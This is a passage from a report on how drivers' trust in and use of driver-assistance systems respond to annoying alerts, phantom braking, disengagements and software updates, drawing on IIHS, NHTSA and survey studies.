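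Steering also caused most of the discomfort when Reagan, Cicchino and Kidd had volunteers briefly try five cars. The volunteers were mostly uncomfortable when lane centering worked poorly around ordinary features like hills and intersections. A commuter with a hill on her route would have this problem every day.

### Warnings that drivers switch off

IIHS has also checked how drivers set these features by sending observers to dealerships to inspect cars brought in for service. The observers count only systems that keep their last setting when the car restarts, so a system that is off has usually been off for a while. The first count covered Hondas at two dealerships. *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2018) then covered nine makes, and *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino,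 2024) covered six.

| Year of count | Cars with a lane system | Lane system on | Front crash system on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 265 | 33% | All but one car |
| 2016 | 983 | 51% | 93% |
| 2023 | 2,384 | 87% | 96% |

The 2016 count is the best evidence for the view that annoyance leads to disuse. Owners who had their lane systems off were more likely to call the warnings distracting and unnecessary. Cars with higher mileage were also less likely to have the systems on, as we would expect if irritation builds up over months. But the observers saw each car only once, so this difference may instead be because the higher-mileage cars had older designs or different kinds of owners.

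The 2023 count suggests that carmakers have since fixed much of the problem. According to IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017), drivers in the 2016 count were somewhat more likely to leave a lane warning on if it vibrated (54%) than if it beeped (46%). By 2023, four of the six makers mainly used vibration or let the driver choose it. Nearly all the cars could steer back toward the lane as well as warn.

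Carmakers had also made the systems harder to turn off. In 2016, the Volvo XC90 was the only model that required several menu steps to switch off lane keeping, and 86% of XC90s had it on. In 2023, a little more than half of the cars worked that way, according to IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024). So part of the rise to 87% may reflect drivers who did not find the setting. The mix of makes also changed, and in 2023 the rate still ranged from 56% to 99% depending on the make.

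Audible alerts remain unpopular. Cox and colleagues found that visual speed warnings were on in about 70% of the cars that had them, but audible ones were on in only 14%. Some of the drivers with the sound off may never have turned it on. People do accept some alerts. In IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system*, 87% of nearly 3,500 owners said they keep their car's attention monitor on every time or most times they drive.

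Surveys elsewhere use a looser measure, with different results. Which?'s *Car safety tech driving motorists round the bend* reports that 54% of UK drivers turn off at least one of five assistance features at least some of the time, and 42% turn off lane-keep assist. A driver who does so on one narrow road counts the same as one who does so on every trip. Collision Repair Mag's *Safety Switch* reports that in an Australian survey by Monash University, 20% of drivers had deliberately turned off such features, and 41% of that group said they didn't trust the technology to work.

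### What drivers give up

We can roughly estimate the loss for lane warnings. IIHS found in 2017 that lane departure warning cut the relevant crashes by 11% and the relevant injury crashes by 21%. It suggested that these reductions were smaller than in some other studies partly because drivers switched the feature off. One of those studies, a Swedish study of Volvos, found 53% fewer relevant injury crashes.

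If half of the drivers in the American study had the warning on, as in the 2016 count, and were otherwise like the rest, an 11% reduction overall would mean a reduction of about 22% among those who used it. Disuse would then have halved the possible benefit. Nobody knows how many of those drivers had it on, though. Another IIHS study found that incapacitation, such as falling asleep or a medical emergency, played a role in a third of lane-drift crashes, and a warning may not help a driver who can't respond.

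There is no comparable figure for partial automation. Mason, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, point out that less is known about how ACC and lane centering affect crash risk, and that people usually regard them as convenience features. A driver who never turns on lane centering gives up some comfort on long drives but may not give up any safety. This leaves a serious gap in the argument that disuse does more harm than inattention, because much of the evidence that disuse reduces safety comes from warnings and emergency braking.

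### Automation that owners rarely turn on

Mason and colleagues surveyed American drivers through an online crowdsourcing platform. Of these, 2,267 had bought a car with some driver assistance in the past five years. The table combines answers from buyers of new and used cars who said their car had the feature.

| How often owners use it | ACC | Lane centering |
|---|---|---|
| Almost every time or most of the time | 40% | 41% |
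| Sometimes | 35% | 30% |
| Rarely | 16% | 18% |
| Never | 8% | 11% |

Distrust doesn't fully explain these figures. Among the same owners, 79% agreed that they could trust ACC and 88% that it was useful, yet about 25% rarely or never used it. Even if that 25% included everyone who didn't agree that ACC was useful, roughly one owner in eight found it useful but rarely or never used it. Some of them may not drive on highways much.

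Another 8% of new-car buyers and 12% of used-car buyers weren't sure whether their car had ACC, and more were unsure about lane centering. The true figures are probably higher, since the researchers excluded people who said they weren't familiar with any of these systems. Fewer than one buyer in six said the seller had explained when the systems might not work as expected.

In *Information on advanced features is less likely to reach used car buyers*, IIHS warned that used-car buyers know less about these features, trust them less, and might therefore use them less. Mason and colleagues found almost no difference in use between used-car and new-car buyers. Their respondents weren't a random sample, but the result still counts against the idea that a lack of information at the dealership is a major cause of disuse.

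More automation doesn't necessarily make owners happier either. CarPro's *Cadillac Tops JD Power 2026 Power Automotive Technology Satisfaction Study* (2026) describes a survey of 68,084 people who had owned a new car for 90 days. They rated Level 2 systems that require hands on the wheel above hands-free ones for overall experience, although the hands-free systems had slightly fewer problems (13.8 per 100 vehicles, against 14.3). Hands-free owners may expect more of their cars, or the extra monitoring may bother them. Owners can also cancel automation sold as a monthly subscription, as Tesla's is, though they might cancel more because of the price than the driving.

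### What drivers say they want

U.S. drivers have become more likely to want partial automation, which suggests that annoyance is not turning the public against it. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports a nationally representative survey of about 2,000 drivers a year. Drivers watched a video about the levels of automation, then chose the one they would be most comfortable owning if cost were no barrier. The share choosing Level 2 ranged from 20% to 26% and rose over time. Trust in Level 2 to avoid a crash also rose, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell.

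The survey also included 316 drivers who answered twice, once in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. More than half of those who first wanted Level 5 later chose something lower, and nearly half of those who wanted no automation later chose something higher. Some of this movement is inevitable, because drivers who start at either extreme can only change in one direction. But the published percentages imply that the share choosing Level 2 rose from 24% to about 32%, which that effect alone doesn't explain. These 316 drivers aren't necessarily typical of the country.

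All the concerns about Level 2 became less common. In 2025, 47% of drivers were very or extremely concerned that it might malfunction, 44% that drivers might rely on it too much, and 30% that it would be distracting or annoying. The public seems more worried about over-reliance than annoyance, although many of these people were judging a description and may never have used such a system.

### Why regular users switch it off

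Sina Nordhoff and colleagues at Delft University of Technology and Toyota surveyed people who already used partial automation. In late 2020 and early 2021, they recruited respondents through Tesla charging stations in the Netherlands, Tesla owners' clubs, online forums and an email to Toyota staff. *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* analyzes 1,137 responses. *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers* analyzes 628 responses from the same survey, all from people who used the automation at least monthly.

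In the smaller group, 76% agreed that they switch the system off when they don't trust it, and 68% when driving is fun. Only 26% agreed that they do so when they get bored, and 22% when they notice they are getting sleepy. The 76% doesn't measure how often drivers distrust the system, so someone who distrusts it twice a year could agree. In the larger group, 77% said they could trust their car, yet 41% were sometimes unwilling to hand over control to it.

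To see what goes with heavier use, the researchers fitted a structural equation model. It first combines related answers into one score. The trust score, for example, combines trust in the car to keep its distance, trust in it to stay centered, and overall trust. The researchers then draw arrows showing which scores they think influence which others, and the model estimates the strength of all the arrows together. In the 2023 analysis, the part that predicts use looks like this, with each score measured in standard deviations:

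use = 0.435 × trust + 0.065 × perceived benefits + 0.020 × perceived safety + everything else

Among drivers who see the same benefits and feel equally safe, the model predicts that one whose trust is a standard deviation higher will use the automation about 0.44 standard deviations more. Of these three factors, only trust was a statistically significant predictor of use. Drivers with more trust were also less likely to switch the system off because it was distracting or confusing (−0.17) or because they didn't need it (−0.25).

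The ranking was different in the 2021 analysis, where the expectation that automation makes driving more comfortable and pleasant had the strongest link with use (0.31), ahead of trust (0.21). People who trust the system also tend to enjoy it, so a model can't easily separate the two effects, and small changes in the sample or the assumed causal links can change which appears stronger. A carmaker that wants more people to use its system would work on reliability if trust matters more, and on usefulness if expected comfort and pleasure matter more.

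The model also assumes that trust leads to use and can't confirm it. People who use the automation every day may come to trust it because they use it. A single survey can't show whether anyone's trust or use has changed. The 2023 analysis also excluded people who used the system less than monthly, which removed nearly everyone who had given up on it.

### When switching off is good judgment

Critics of the idea of disuse can argue that drivers often have good reasons to turn these systems off. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios interviewed 35 Americans who had driven with ACC and automatic steering for more than six months, and many of their reasons for not using the systems were sensible. One didn't use ACC in the city because it couldn't detect stop signs and the blocks were short. Another took over near road works after the car began driving into a construction area marked by a cone. Several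 took over in school zones because a child might run out. Some reasons had more to do with comfort or manners, such as the car hesitating at a four-way stop while other drivers waited.

The researchers argue that switching off the automation weakens the car's ability to respond to hazards. But a driver who takes over where the system performs badly is following the manual, and automatic emergency braking usually stays on when she does. Her trust is better calibrated than that of someone who leaves lane centering on through a work zone. The novices in the Utah study likewise used the automation less when conditions were difficult.

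Drivers may have had good reason to turn off their lane systems permanently. In a follow-up to the 2016 count, described by Cox and colleagues, drivers were more likely to leave on the lane departure prevention systems that intervened earlier and prevented more drifts. The University of Melbourne's *Driver assist technology saves lives* mentions Australasian tests in which some cars made jerky steering corrections that were hard to override. A 75-year-old woman told Which? that her car's steering wheel turned suddenly when she crossed the center line to get around parked cars.

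Drivers are less able to judge a system that rarely benefits them. Our commuter can learn within a week that lane centering struggles in the construction zone. But as with false braking, she would notice many needless lane warnings before one prevented a crash. Turning off lane centering for a few minutes is therefore more likely to be good judgment than turning off lane warnings permanently.

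## What phantom braking, false alerts and sudden disengagements do to trust

Suppose our commuter has used lane centering for two months without trouble, and one morning the car brakes hard on an empty stretch of highway. Her trust might fall to a level that better matches the car's abilities, it might collapse and she stops using the automation, or it might hardly change. Owners describe all three outcomes. Their accounts suggest the reaction depends mostly on whether the driver could see the failure coming and how dangerous it felt. But few researchers have measured drivers' trust before and after such events on real roads.

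### How these events arise

Phantom braking is partly a side effect of braking for real obstacles. The software works from camera or radar data, which can be ambiguous, so a car that reacts to weak evidence will sometimes brake for a shadow. Designers can make it wait for stronger evidence, but then it may brake too late for a stopped truck. *Cause-and-Effect Analysis of ADAS* (2022) examined consumer complaints about driver assistance and attributed 85 of them (7.4%) to false alarms that led to hard braking and another 22 to false alarms that led to unintended braking.

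False alerts often come from the driver-monitoring system. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, report interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and FSD Beta, the test version of Full Self-Driving. One driver got hands-off warnings with a hand resting on the wheel. Another got a warning to take over while wearing sunglasses, apparently because the camera couldn't confirm where the driver was looking. Drivers who nudge the wheel so the sensor detects their hands can push too hard and switch off the automated steering, sometimes mid-curve.

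Sudden disengagements can happen when the car loses track of the lane. One interviewee described a ramp with no painted line, where the system sounded an alarm and switched off, and the car began to slow down. The car can also drift at a lane split while the system stays on. If no dotted line separates an exit lane from the main road, the lane seems to widen, and the car may move toward the middle of it until the two lanes part. The driver then has very little time to correct it.

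### The first seconds after a disengagement

The most detailed road evidence on disengagements comes from *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, an MIT study in which Gershon, Mehler and Reimer lent Cadillacs with Super Cruise to 14 Boston-area drivers for a month each in 2018 and 2019. The drivers covered 5,514 miles with Super Cruise on, and the system started 265 disengagements, or about one every 21 miles. At that rate, our commuter would average slightly more than one on each 26-mile highway stretch. Individual drivers had between 0 and 52 disengagements during their month.

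An event counted if Super Cruise alerted the driver to take over immediately. The cause could be a sensor failure, a construction zone, or the driver accelerating beyond the limits of the cruise control. Most events happened in daylight and on dry roads, and only about 6% were on ramps, in construction zones or in tunnels, so drivers may have found many of them hard to foresee.

The researchers analyzed the 187 events in which they could see the driver's eyes and hands and Super Cruise had been on for at least ten seconds:

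| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of glances at the road, within 5 seconds | 83% | 68% |
| Share of glances at the instrument display, within 5 seconds | 8% | 27% |
| Shifts of gaze between areas, within 10 seconds | 845 | 1,218 |
| Length of a long glance at the road (85th percentile) | 6.6 seconds | 1.8 seconds |

Drivers looked at the road less at the moment they had to start steering. Gershon and colleagues think the drivers were checking the display to find out what had happened. The drivers also looked less at phones and the center screen, which suggests that they put other tasks aside.

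Before Super Cruise disengaged, drivers had both hands off the wheel 78% of the time. Most had at least one hand back on it within about 1.5 seconds, but they took about 6 seconds to start looking back at the road. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels nearly 600 feet in that time. Drivers who had been hands-free took 2.4 seconds to resume steering, compared with 1.8 seconds for those with a hand on the wheel. These delays are less dangerous than they sound because Super Cruise keeps steering until the driver does, and the speed control stayed on in 89% of cases.

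The study included no trust ratings, but these disengagements evidently didn't stop drivers from relying on Super Cruise. Drivers had an average of 19 in a month and still used the system hands-free most of the time. We can't tell whether they became more cautious after the first few, because the researchers did not compare early events with later ones. Super Cruise also alerts the driver when it hands back control, whereas phantom braking comes without warning.

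### Phantom braking and the US investigation

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into phantom braking in Teslas on February 16, 2022. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), owners had sent 354 complaints in nine months about the roughly 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. They said the cars braked without warning at highway speeds, often several times in one drive. The investigation covered braking with ACC on, including as part of Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, but not automatic emergency braking.

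NHTSA closed the case on June 29, 2026, without requiring Tesla to do anything. By then the agency had received 1,182 complaints, and the case had grown to cover 695,000 cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) says that in the typical complaint, the car slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The agency found no collisions and judged the demonstrated hazard to be low, but it added that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

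Reports have since almost stopped, with 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla's data partly linked the problem to its mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone, and Tesla released software changes aimed at it in early 2022. The braking has probably become less common, but complaint counts are a poor measure of how often it happens because they also depend on news coverage. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tesla ‘phantom braking’ issue is focus of federal safety probe* (2022) reports that owners sent hundreds of complaints in one month after a *Washington Post* article about the problem. Complaints could also fall because owners get used to the braking or stop using the system.

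The absence of crashes matters less to a driver's trust than to a safety regulator. WHYY's *Tesla faces another US investigation* reports that many owners who complained said they had feared being hit from behind on a freeway. A driver can feel that fear every time the car brakes for no reason, even if nobody ever hits her.

### The theory of loss and recovery

Laboratory research since the early 1990s suggests that trust drops after a failure and then gradually recovers. In 1992, Lee and Moray reported this pattern in people who ran a simulated pasteurization plant with automatic controls that sometimes failed. A simplified version of the idea looks like this:

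trust after a trip = trust before + recovery rate × (usual level − trust before) − drop, if something went wrong

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the commuter's usual trust level is 6 out of 7, a phantom braking lowers it by 2 points, and each trip closes a tenth of the remaining gap. Her trust falls to 4, then rises to 5.3 after ten trouble-free trips, or one working week, and to 5.8 after 22. If phantom braking happens once in 100 trips, she recovers long before the next one. If it happens every fifth trip, each drop comes before she has recovered from the last, and her trust eventually settles into a cycle between about 1.1 and 2.8.

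The formula assumes that she keeps using the automation. If she turns it off for a month, she has no good trips to restore her trust. A driver who stops using it out of fear might therefore stay distrustful much longer than one who keeps using it, even if the same event initially lowered both drivers' trust by the same number of points.

Later work suggests that some failures damage trust more than others. *Investigating Driver Experience and Augmented Reality Head-Up Displays in Autonomous Vehicles* (Dikmen, 2017) summarizes several of these findings. Muir and Moray found that trust falls less after an error if the operator can step in and compensate for it. Dzindolet and others found that explaining why an error occurred can raise trust despite the error. Lees and Lee found that false alarms reduce reliance, while accurate alarms that drivers don't need increase trust. By that reasoning,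 braking for a pedestrian the commuter has already seen may increase her trust, while braking for a shadow will reduce it, even though she needed neither.

People can also adjust their trust quickly to how well a system performs. Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, showed 42 people 30 videos of takeovers in which the system was right 95%, 80% or 70% of the time. Participants' trust ratings soon matched the system's accuracy, whether they had started with too much trust or too little, but a measure based on their behavior still depended on their initial trust. This is evidence that bad events can correct trust, although the participants were watching videos and faced no physical danger.

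### Whether owners lose trust

Dikmen surveyed Tesla owners online in 2016. Of 109 Autopilot users, 68 said the car had done something unexpected with Autopilot on. About three quarters of the events they described involved lane detection, such as swerving or heading for an exit, and 16% involved speed, such as sudden braking. Almost all of these drivers took over, and most switched Autopilot back on once the situation had passed.

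Owners' trust in Autopilot seems to have survived such incidents. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their trust at 4.02 on average at the time of the survey, and remembered it as 2.83 when they first used Autopilot. Trust rose both in drivers who had experienced an incident and in those who hadn't. Drivers who had experienced one trusted Autopilot less, but they also remembered trusting it less at the start. The incident can't have lowered their initial trust, although it might have affected how they remembered it. Perhaps less trusting drivers are quicker to notice that something has gone wrong, or more likely to report it.

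Among drivers who had experienced an incident, those who thought the incident was riskier used Autopilot less often (a correlation of −0.27), but their trust hardly differed (−0.09). An incident may therefore affect how often drivers use the system more than how much they say they trust it. This evidence is weak because it comes from a single survey and only 68 drivers, and people who had given up on Autopilot were probably less likely to respond.

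The people Nordhoff and De Winter interviewed had many complaints, but most still trusted Autopilot. *I will raise my hand and say ‘I over-trust Autopilot’* (Nordhoff and Hagenzieker, 2024) reports that 93% of them trusted it and none distrusted it, after an average of 27 months of use. Only 42% trusted FSD Beta, and 36% distrusted it. They still used FSD Beta at least as often as Autopilot, and some said they liked testing it. These were enthusiasts recruited mostly through online groups, so the results show that trust can survive bad events but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

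### Failures drivers can predict

The same interviews suggest why a failure barely bothers one driver but leads another to stop using the system. The table shows what five of Nordhoff and De Winter's interviewees did after different problems.

| What went wrong | Could the driver see it coming? | What the driver did |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong map data at one freeway corner | Yes, it was always the same corner | Switched Autopilot off for the corner, then on again |
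| Lane paint disappeared | Usually, by watching the road | Sometimes switched it off for that stretch, then on again |
| The car asked the driver to take over for no clear reason | No | Drove manually for 30 seconds, then switched it on again |
| The car took a freeway exit it shouldn't have, nearly causing an accident | No | Left it off for the rest of a 30-minute drive |
| The car braked from 80 to about 40 mph with cars behind | No | Left it off for about a month |

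The driver who dealt calmly with missing lane paint also had trouble with phantom braking, and for a while used the automation only when no other cars were around. The driver's general attitude to technology is unlikely to explain the difference, since both reactions came from the same person. The driver could work around missing paint by watching for it, but had no way to tell when the car would brake.

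Predictable failures can improve the calibration of a driver's trust. A driver who learns that the car handles one freeway corner badly can avoid that corner and keep trusting the car elsewhere. After phantom braking in clear weather on an open road, a driver learns only that it could happen again anywhere. She can trust the car less overall, but she has no particular place or condition to be careful about.

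Randomness only partly explains how long drivers stayed away from automation. The unexplained request to take over seemed as random as the phantom braking, but that driver stopped using automation for only half a minute. The two events that kept drivers away for longer were frightening as well as unexpected. No failure in the table was both predictable and frightening, probably because drivers who expect a failure take over before it becomes dangerous.

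Drivers also differ in how well they think they can predict the same system. In a blog post for the London School of Economics, Kari Koskinen and colleagues describe discussions on an online forum for Tesla drivers. Some drivers had learned how Autopilot might behave in different situations, planned their responses, and kept or gained trust. Others had been through similar incidents but felt less able to predict the system, and they kept using it under some stress. A third group switched it off in certain situations or stopped using it altogether, and some regretted buying it. The groups differed mainly in how much control they felt they had. Feeling in control might protect trust, but drivers who already trust a system may also be more inclined to believe they understand it.

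Drivers can also be wrong about when the system will fail. A driver whose car has phantom-braked ten times in bright sun may decide that shadows are the cause and relax on cloudy days. If she is wrong about the cause, her trust will have recovered without becoming better calibrated.

### When taking over is easy

Drivers may also tolerate a failure because they can correct it at once. With this in mind, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) reexamined the same interviews in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*. They were studying meaningful human control, the principle that people should remain morally responsible for what an automated system does. One condition is that the system's behavior should match the reasons of the people involved. A car that brakes sharply when the driver has a reason to slow down smoothly fails that condition.

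The researchers searched 99 transcripts for passages that mentioned a driving task close to words about trust or safety, then judged each passage by hand. For braking, they found the following:

| What the driver expressed | Car braked as the driver wanted | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe | 19 | 7 |
| Feeling unsafe | 0 | 21 |
| Trust | 8 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 5 |

Drivers who experienced bad braking usually felt unsafe or lacked trust, but one felt very safe because they kept a foot near the accelerator and could quickly override sudden braking. Suryana and colleagues conclude that being able to take over easily and having good experiences can keep trust from falling, which agrees with Muir and Moray's laboratory findings.

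Only two passages give evidence about trust itself, and neither is about phantom braking. One driver found it easy to take over whenever something felt wrong and grew more comfortable over time. The other had to brake because the car didn't react to a long trailer moving into the lane, but still found driving with the system relaxing and less tiring. The driver with a foot near the accelerator described feeling safe, not trust. Someone who guards the pedal for the whole trip might feel safe because she doesn't trust the car. The word search also counted "comfort" as a sign of both trust and safety, so it couldn't separate the two cleanly.

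### A near miss or a nuisance

The same braking can be a nuisance or a near miss, depending on how closely another car is following. Suppose the commuter's car slows steadily from 65 to 50 mph in two seconds, which is typical of the complaints to NHTSA. If the driver behind her did nothing, a car following two seconds back would lose 22 feet of its roughly 190-foot gap in that time. A car half a second back would lose the same 22 feet from a gap of about 48 feet, or nearly half. In either case, the gap would keep shrinking until she or the driver behind her reacted.

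Some drivers adjust for phantom braking. One of Nordhoff and De Winter's interviewees turned the system off when somebody followed closely because she feared it would brake by mistake. That is a sensible way to limit the danger of a failure she can't predict. A trust rating might not show this change, because she could trust the car as much as before but rely on it only when a mistake would be harmless.

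Nuisances can reduce use without frightening anyone, as when owners permanently switch off lane warnings. Several interviewees avoided the automation when they had passengers. One driver's wife refused to put up with FSD Beta, partly because of the beeps and alarms. In such a case, the driver uses the system less because a passenger dislikes it, and a researcher who looked only at miles driven with the system on might mistake this for lost trust.

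### Ratings before and after logged events

None of these road studies compares a driver's trust just before and just after an event. Dikmen relied on drivers' memories, the interviewees described events long afterwards, and Gershon and colleagues recorded only behavior. In the government study described earlier, average trust dipped in the first week and then recovered, but the researchers did not link the weekly ratings to particular failures.

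To find out whether bad events correct drivers' trust or destroy it, a study could record every phantom braking, false alert and system-started disengagement, and ask drivers after each trip to quickly rate their trust in speed control and steering separately. If bad events correct trust, the rating should fall mainly for the function that failed, and mostly in similar conditions. If they destroy it, both ratings should fall and stay low. Drivers would also need to say whether they had expected the event and whether it frightened them, and the rear camera could show how close the car behind was.

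Such a study would need many drivers as well as many months. At one phantom braking per 100 trips, 100 commuters like ours would together have about 40 in four weeks and about 240 in six months. Those 240 events might be enough to compare predictable events with random ones, and near misses with nuisances. The researchers would also have to keep questioning drivers who switched the automation off after a scare.

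## What happens to trust when software updates change the system

A driver who has learned when her car brakes unnecessarily may have to learn it again after a software update. Carmakers send updates wirelessly, so the automation can change overnight. Her trust can then be too high or too low for the new version, even if she judged the old one correctly. Release notes and regulators' files show fairly well what carmakers changed, but there is very little evidence of how drivers' trust responded.

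### An old record and a new version

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the commuter's car brakes for no reason once in 100 trips, and an update raises that to once in 20. In the six months before the update (240 trips), this happens to her about twice. In the two weeks after it (20 trips), it happens once more. If she judges the car on all 260 trips, it seems to brake falsely about once in 87 trips, which makes it look more than four times as reliable as it now is. She could ignore the earlier trips, but then she has only 20 trips and one event to go on. If an update instead fixes the braking, she may underestimate the car's reliability and keep her foot ready at the accelerator for a fault that no longer exists.

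How much of her experience still applies depends on what the update changed:

- If it changed driving skill, such as how early the car brakes for slower traffic, her experience of that function is out of date.
- If it changed where the system works, she has no experience of it in the new places and may assume it is as good there as on the highway.
- If it changed driver monitoring, the car drives no better or worse than before, but she may take fewer warnings as a sign that it needs less supervision.
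- If it changed the displays, she gets different information about the same automation, which may help or mislead her.

Updates can also break things that worked. Barry, in Consumer Reports, describes a Volvo XC90 driver who crashed in May 2025 after an update affected the car's braking, and Jeeps that lost power on the road in October 2025 after a failed update. Both manufacturers fixed the errors with further updates. Neither fault was in partial automation, but both give drivers good reason to be a little more careful in the first days after any update.

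### How drivers learn what changed

In his 2016 survey of Tesla owners, Dikmen asked 109 Autopilot users how they had learned about the update's features. About 79% had read the release notes and 74% had used online forums, while only 7% had asked the company. Around 70% used more than one source. Dikmen suggests that the release notes may have seemed incomplete, or that owners wanted to know how a limitation described in them affected driving on real roads. He recruited many of these owners through forums, and more than half called themselves computer experts, so typical owners probably do less research.

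Trying an updated system may improve a driver's understanding of it or their confidence in that understanding, but not necessarily both. Jimin Kim's 2024 University of Iowa dissertation, *Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates*, examined these two measures. With a collision warning and intervention system, people who had experienced it were more confident but understood it no better. With a system that assisted with control of the car, people who had experienced it understood it better but weren't necessarily more confident. One possible reason is that a driver can watch steering assistance work all the time, whereas a collision system rarely activates.

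Kim also found that features shared by the old and new systems helped people understand the new one, while inconsistencies made it harder. Confidence in one's own understanding isn't the same as trust in the car, but a driver who is sure she understands an update but doesn't is likely to rely on it when she shouldn't.

Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, described this kind of learning over a longer period in a 2017 study of her own six months driving a Tesla Model S. She recorded how aware she was of her surroundings and what went wrong with the automation. She reported problems with driver training and with forming an accurate idea of what the car would do. She was also confused about which mode was active, found that modes interacted in unexpected ways, and was susceptible to distraction. Her awareness varied more than in ordinary driving, and instead of controlling the car continuously,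 she gave it a series of separate commands and made more complicated decisions.

An update could bring back any of these problems for a driver who had already overcome them. But the diary can't show how much updates matter, because it follows one driver, who was gaining experience while the software changed. If month five went differently from month one, the cause could be what she had learned or what Tesla had changed. As an expert on automation, she may also notice confusion that most owners would miss.

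### Losing the radar

After Tesla switched to cameras alone in mid-2021, a buyer could get a car with the same name as her neighbor's but different sensors, so the neighbor's good experience was a poor guide to how her own car would behave.

In October 2021, soon after changing its cars' sensors, Tesla recalled a version of Full Self-Driving because an update had caused false alarms in automatic emergency braking, according to the AI Incident Database. Phantom braking complaints then rose to 107 in three months, from 34 in the previous 22 months. The recall and the change of sensors came too close together to tell from the complaints which was responsible for the rise. The recall itself may also have prompted complaints, since NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists it among the events that coincided with them. Nobody seems to have measured whether owners' trust recovered after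 Tesla's software fixes in early 2022.

### A recall that arrived as an update

On December 12, 2023, Tesla recalled about 2.03 million US cars with Autopilot. NHTSA had found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. Most updates give drivers more automation, but this one was meant to make them misuse it less. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists its five parts:

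| Problem | What changed for the driver |
|---|---|
| Not realizing that automatic steering has switched off | An optional setting starts Autopilot with one pull of the lever. With it on, an accidental turn of the wheel also cancels speed control, so the car slows noticeably |
| Using Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks when approaching traffic controls, such as stop lights |
| Losing attention right after switching it on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
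| Losing attention later | A one-week lockout after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether the cabin camera is available |
| Missing the warnings | Larger text, higher on the center screen (Model 3 and Model Y only) |

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 98.8% of the recalled cars had the recall fix by the end of 2025. Drivers could still notice little difference, because the one-pull setting was off by default on cars already on the road and they could turn it on or off even while moving. Tesla also later changed the closer monitoring that follows activation.

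In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). It had identified 20 crashes in cars with the fix. When its engineers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. In Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*, Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said Tesla had tried to do as little as it could get away with. The camera test supports him on one part of the fix, but the 20 crashes are weaker evidence because we don't know how many there would have been without the fix.

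NHTSA then asked Tesla for data that bear on how drivers responded. It requested the date each car installed the update, along with weekly Autopilot miles and hands-on-wheel warnings for cars with and without the fix. If stricter monitoring annoyed drivers into using Autopilot less, their weekly Autopilot miles should fall after the update. The warnings would be harder to interpret because the fix changed when the car gives them, so a rise might reflect stricter monitoring rather than less attentive drivers. NHTSA doesn't appear to have published a conclusion.

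### Full Self-Driving from version 13 to version 15

Tesla began releasing version 13 of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in late 2024, to cars with its newest computer. The next major release, version 14, came in October 2025. According to the release notes, reprinted in Electrek's *Tesla releases FSD v14, first major update in a year* (2025), the new features included pulling over for emergency vehicles, parking in a garage or driveway of the driver's choice, and warning of residue on the inside of the windshield that might block the front camera.

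Some changes to the controls matter as much for trust and reliance. Drivers had used a scroll wheel to set exactly how far above or below the speed limit the car could go. In version 14, the same wheel selects a driving style, so an owner who rolls it up out of habit to gain a few miles an hour gets a more assertive car with a higher top speed. Kim found that drivers have difficulty with this kind of inconsistency. Tesla also turned off, by default, the requirement that drivers press the brake to confirm they want to start the system. Removing this step could lead people to use the system more often without trusting it more, so a rise in use after version 14 would be weak evidence of growing trust.

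Drivers also got conflicting messages about supervision. In the release notes, Tesla told them to remain attentive and not become complacent. Two months later, according to Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Tells Tesla Owners To Text And Drive*, an owner with version 14 posted that the car had given no warning while they looked at a phone, and asked whether texting was allowed. Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Safety experts told Fortune (2025) that texting while driving is illegal. The post shows how an owner can treat a missing warning as permission, though one post doesn't establish how Tesla had changed the monitoring.

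The lack of a warning can also mislead drivers in bad weather. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) described crashes in which Full Self-Driving did not detect that its cameras' view was impaired, or alerted the driver only just before impact. Tesla had developed a better way to detect the problem, but CBT News reports that it might have prevented only three of the nine crashes under review. The agency was still trying to find out which cars could get it, so a driver who hears that Tesla has improved the alerts may not know whether her car has the improvement.

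In August 2026, a driver reported that version 14.3.7 had failed to stop at an active railroad crossing and nearly driven into a train (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*). In October, Tesla released version 14.3.13 with the same release notes as the previous version (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Tesla FSD V14.3.13 rolls out with unchanged release notes*). An owner worried about railroad crossings could not have learned from those notes whether anything had been fixed.

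Version 15 followed in November, with a feature called Reality View and a claim that the system is 25 times safer. Cole (2026), in *Tesla rolls out V15 Full Self-Driving with Reality View*, reports Electrek's objection that the calculation lacks driving data. A month earlier, Tesla had promised unsupervised driving in customers' cars the following year (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). Claims like these could raise an owner's trust in her current version before she has driven with it.

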